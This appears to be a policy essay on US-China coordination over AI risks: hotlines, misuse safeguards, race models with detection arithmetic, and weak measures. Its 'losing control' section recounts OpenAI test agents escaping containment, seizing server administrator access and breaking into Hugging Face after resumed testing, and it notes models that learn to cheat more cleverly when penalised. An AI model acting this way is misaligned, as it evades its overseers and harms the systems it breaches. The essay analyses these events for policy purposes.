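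A channel would therefore help most in a slow crisis, where officials have days to argue about what happened. It would help much less if an AI agent disrupted nuclear command and leaders had only minutes to respond. Karson and Koh point out that the existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. The American-Soviet hotline of 1963 has a better record. Christian Ruhl notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that leaders used it during the Six-Day War and other crises.

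Promises of human control also have a gap, because people can act on false information from AI. In the spring of 2026, US forces launched an operation to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, written with a chatbot's help, wrongly said that the ship carried nuclear weapons materials. Aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake, according to CNN's account in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. People launched that operation, so a promise to keep humans in charge would not have prevented it. A rule requiring someone to check AI-assisted intelligence against another source might have, and either military could adopt one on its own.

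### Criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants terrorists to use its country's models, so this danger suits parallel action better than the others. Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten critical information infrastructure (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). According to Karson and Koh, Bessent said in May that within four to eight weeks the two governments would start discussing a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The AI items the two governments published in September did not include such a protocol.

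Misuse is hard to prevent because a criminal needs only one model that will help. Suppose there are 20 sufficiently capable models, and each would refuse a particular criminal 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves the criminal a 64% chance of finding help. If the two governments persuaded the makers of 18 of the models to raise the refusal rate to 99.9%, that chance would fall to about 11%. The measure would be well worth having, but most of the remaining risk would come from the two unchanged models.

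In a 2025 US government evaluation, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used a common method to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. The figures are old for AI, but they show how far one country's models can lag behind another's on a basic safeguard.

Compliance is unusually easy to check here, because anyone can test a public model. An American laboratory could send the same dangerous requests to a Chinese chatbot each month and see whether the safeguards had improved, without inspecting any site in China. This would not cover models that a developer keeps in-house, but criminals cannot use those unless someone steals them.

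Freely downloadable models are harder to deal with because users can often remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. An effective promise would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models at all. Chinese companies would then lose much of their appeal abroad, so the two governments' interests would no longer match. Defenders would also lose the use of these models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) describes how an open Chinese model helped in the defence against OpenAI's agents.

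Stolen weights create a similar conflict. If a criminal group stole an American model, a warning from the US government would help Chinese hospitals and banks prepare. But Chinese intelligence would also learn that a valuable model had been stolen and might be easy to buy, so the US government would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

### A race that cuts safety work

Tests of public models will not show whether a rival is secretly building something more powerful. Suppose two countries agree to hold back. A country that cheats gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if the other catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings in

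(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

on average. Restraint pays once this is negative, which happens when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If *g* is 3 and *L* is 6, the chance of detection has to exceed one third.

| Situation | *g* | *L* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political commitment** | 3 | 6 | More than 33% |
| **The same limit with legal penalties** | 3 | 9 | More than 25% |
| **Political commitment, but the other side can do little in response** | 3 | 1 | More than 75% |
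| **Political commitment, enormous prize** | 60 | 6 | More than 91% |
| **Enormous prize and legal penalties** | 60 | 9 | More than 87% |

Without legal penalties, *L* comes from the other side resuming work and from lost trust, which makes later deals harder. These losses may be much smaller for the leader than for the follower, because a rival that is well behind does the leader little harm by starting again. The same agreement might therefore need much better monitoring of the United States than of China.

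Legal penalties help, but with these numbers better detection would help more. Penalties hardly matter when a government thinks winning would give it lasting dominance. In that case an agreement needs either almost certain detection or a threatened loss as large as the gain from winning. The experiments on declared data centres have reached high detection rates in the laboratory, but those rates don't apply to a site that inspectors never find.

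Detection also has to come before the cheating country's lead is decisive. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of exposing a secret project each month. If the project takes 12 months to gain a decisive lead, the chance of catching it in time is 46%, above the one third needed to deter cheating. If it takes six months, the chance is 26%, and cheating is worthwhile. The other country also needs time to respond. If restarting its own work takes three months, it has to detect a 12-month project within the first nine months, and the chance of doing so is 37%.

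Governments could raise *L* without a treaty by making countries that cheat lose trade. Robert Trager, of Oxford University, proposes a standards organisation for AI modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up by declaration in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publicly lists countries with weak rules, and banks then do less business with them. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Trager's organisation would certify countries that follow AI safety standards and encourage them to trade AI technology mainly with one another. He thinks governments could build it within months.

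Economic pressure would probably work better on smaller countries than on the United States or China. A bank in a small country cannot do without dollars, but few countries could stop buying American chips to punish the United States for breaking a safety standard.

More information does not always make a race safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 (certain disaster if it wins) and 1 (no danger). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins.

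In a model of a race between two teams, each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either team's skill, each does best to choose a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, because otherwise the follower could overtake it by being less careful. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

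Hostility also affects the risk. If each team values the other's safe success half as much as its own, the 67% falls to 42%. This is some reason to hold talks that reduce hostility, even if they also reveal who is ahead.

The model leaves out agreements, and the information in it is about skill, not about whether anyone is keeping a promise. In the detection model, by contrast, better information about cheating always helps. Gan's model of a pause supports the same conclusion. Katzke goes further and thinks reassurance alone might stop a race that neither side wants. Together, the models suggest that governments should share test methods and evidence of compliance but be careful about revealing how far ahead they are. Public test scores already show a good deal of that, so a dialogue might not reveal much more. None of these models has a track record of predicting what governments do.

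### Losing control of a model

The Hugging Face break-in is also the best evidence on whether ordinary procedures can stop an AI system from escaping control. OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June an alarm led staff to find agents using a software server to send messages and get around the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

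A rule requiring developers to halt a test after an escape, until independent experts agreed it was safe to continue, would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later shut down the model mainly responsible and said that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Such a rule doesn't need a treaty, and an agreement between governments would help only if it spread the rule to developers who would otherwise adopt it only after accidents of their own. Trager reports that Tencent in China, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all found their agents hacking into systems.

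The American and Chinese governments are closer on this subject than they used to be. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended a 2024 meeting in Geneva and said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Karson and Koh note that since then, China's 2025 emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control".

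A notice could also help contain an escape. The September proposal might cover warnings of rogue systems anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. OpenAI's agents used accounts on several outside services during the attack. If a future group of agents rented servers in Shanghai, only Chinese authorities could order the owner to shut down the servers, and the authorities would need to know within hours.

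People disagree about how much of the danger such steps would remove. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says the main things missing were the ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can, and thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He wants shared safety standards and international coordination, but also thinks developers should probably slow down now.

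Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, expect the useful remedies to be more immediate and less sweeping. The break-in fits both accounts. Better containment would probably have stopped these agents, but that does not show it would stop much more capable ones.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten developers each have a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If six of them adopt a procedure that halves their risk, that chance falls to about 13%. If all ten adopt it, it falls to about 10%. That would be a substantial gain from a non-binding promise, but a 10% risk every year would still be hard to accept for anyone who thinks a single loss of control would be fatal.

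The example also assumes that the procedure works. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If an agreement led every developer to adopt the same flawed method, it would spread the flaw to all of them.

### Could weak measures make things worse?

Some critics think such measures would fall short and might also reassure governments that ought to be worried. A minister who has a hotline and a list of completed tests may see less need for security or defences. There is some evidence of this effect within a company, since OpenAI fixed one set of weaknesses, resumed testing and missed the next escape, but there is no comparable evidence about governments and AI. Washington has tightened its chip controls since the Dialogue began, which suggests that the talks have not made it complacent. Governments can reduce the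 risk of false reassurance by stating what each check leaves out, but politicians seldom do this when they announce a success.

MIRI and others who want a treaty might worry more about delay, because a modest agreement can satisfy the public and use up the political will for a stronger one. The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a partial precedent. It greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed people, and governments did not agree on a complete ban for another three decades. But the 1963 ban was itself a binding treaty, and the dispute over inspections might have blocked a complete ban anyway.

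Measures short of a treaty sometimes come before binding agreements, as the Stockholm measures came before binding cuts to forces. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the Lima understanding as "a breaking of the seal" in the Los Angeles Times, although the next administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. For now, there may be little progress towards an AI treaty for such measures to delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

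The risk of leaking secrets is the best supported by evidence. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also use. A notice explaining exactly how the agents had escaped, sent before the software's developer had fixed those flaws, would have given Chinese hackers a way into American companies. To protect the secret, the sender could leave out the method and give only dates, targets and stolen passwords, but this would also remove some of the detail that might convince the receiver. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

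Finally, an agreement might slow the more careful developer. Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it reaches a powerful model first, and a careless one has a 10% chance. If the careful developer has a 90% chance of being first, the total risk is 2.8%. Suppose an agreement halves the careful developer's risk to 1% but slows it enough to cut its chance of being first to 70%. The total risk rises to 3.7%. If that chance fell only to 80%, the total risk would stay at 2.8%.

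These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. It is also unclear which country's developers are more careful. American models resisted misuse far better in the 2025 evaluation, but the July break-in began at an American company. The argument is a serious objection to a pause or compute cap that only one side obeys, but a weak objection to a hotline or to tests that cost a few thousand dollars and delay a release by a few days.
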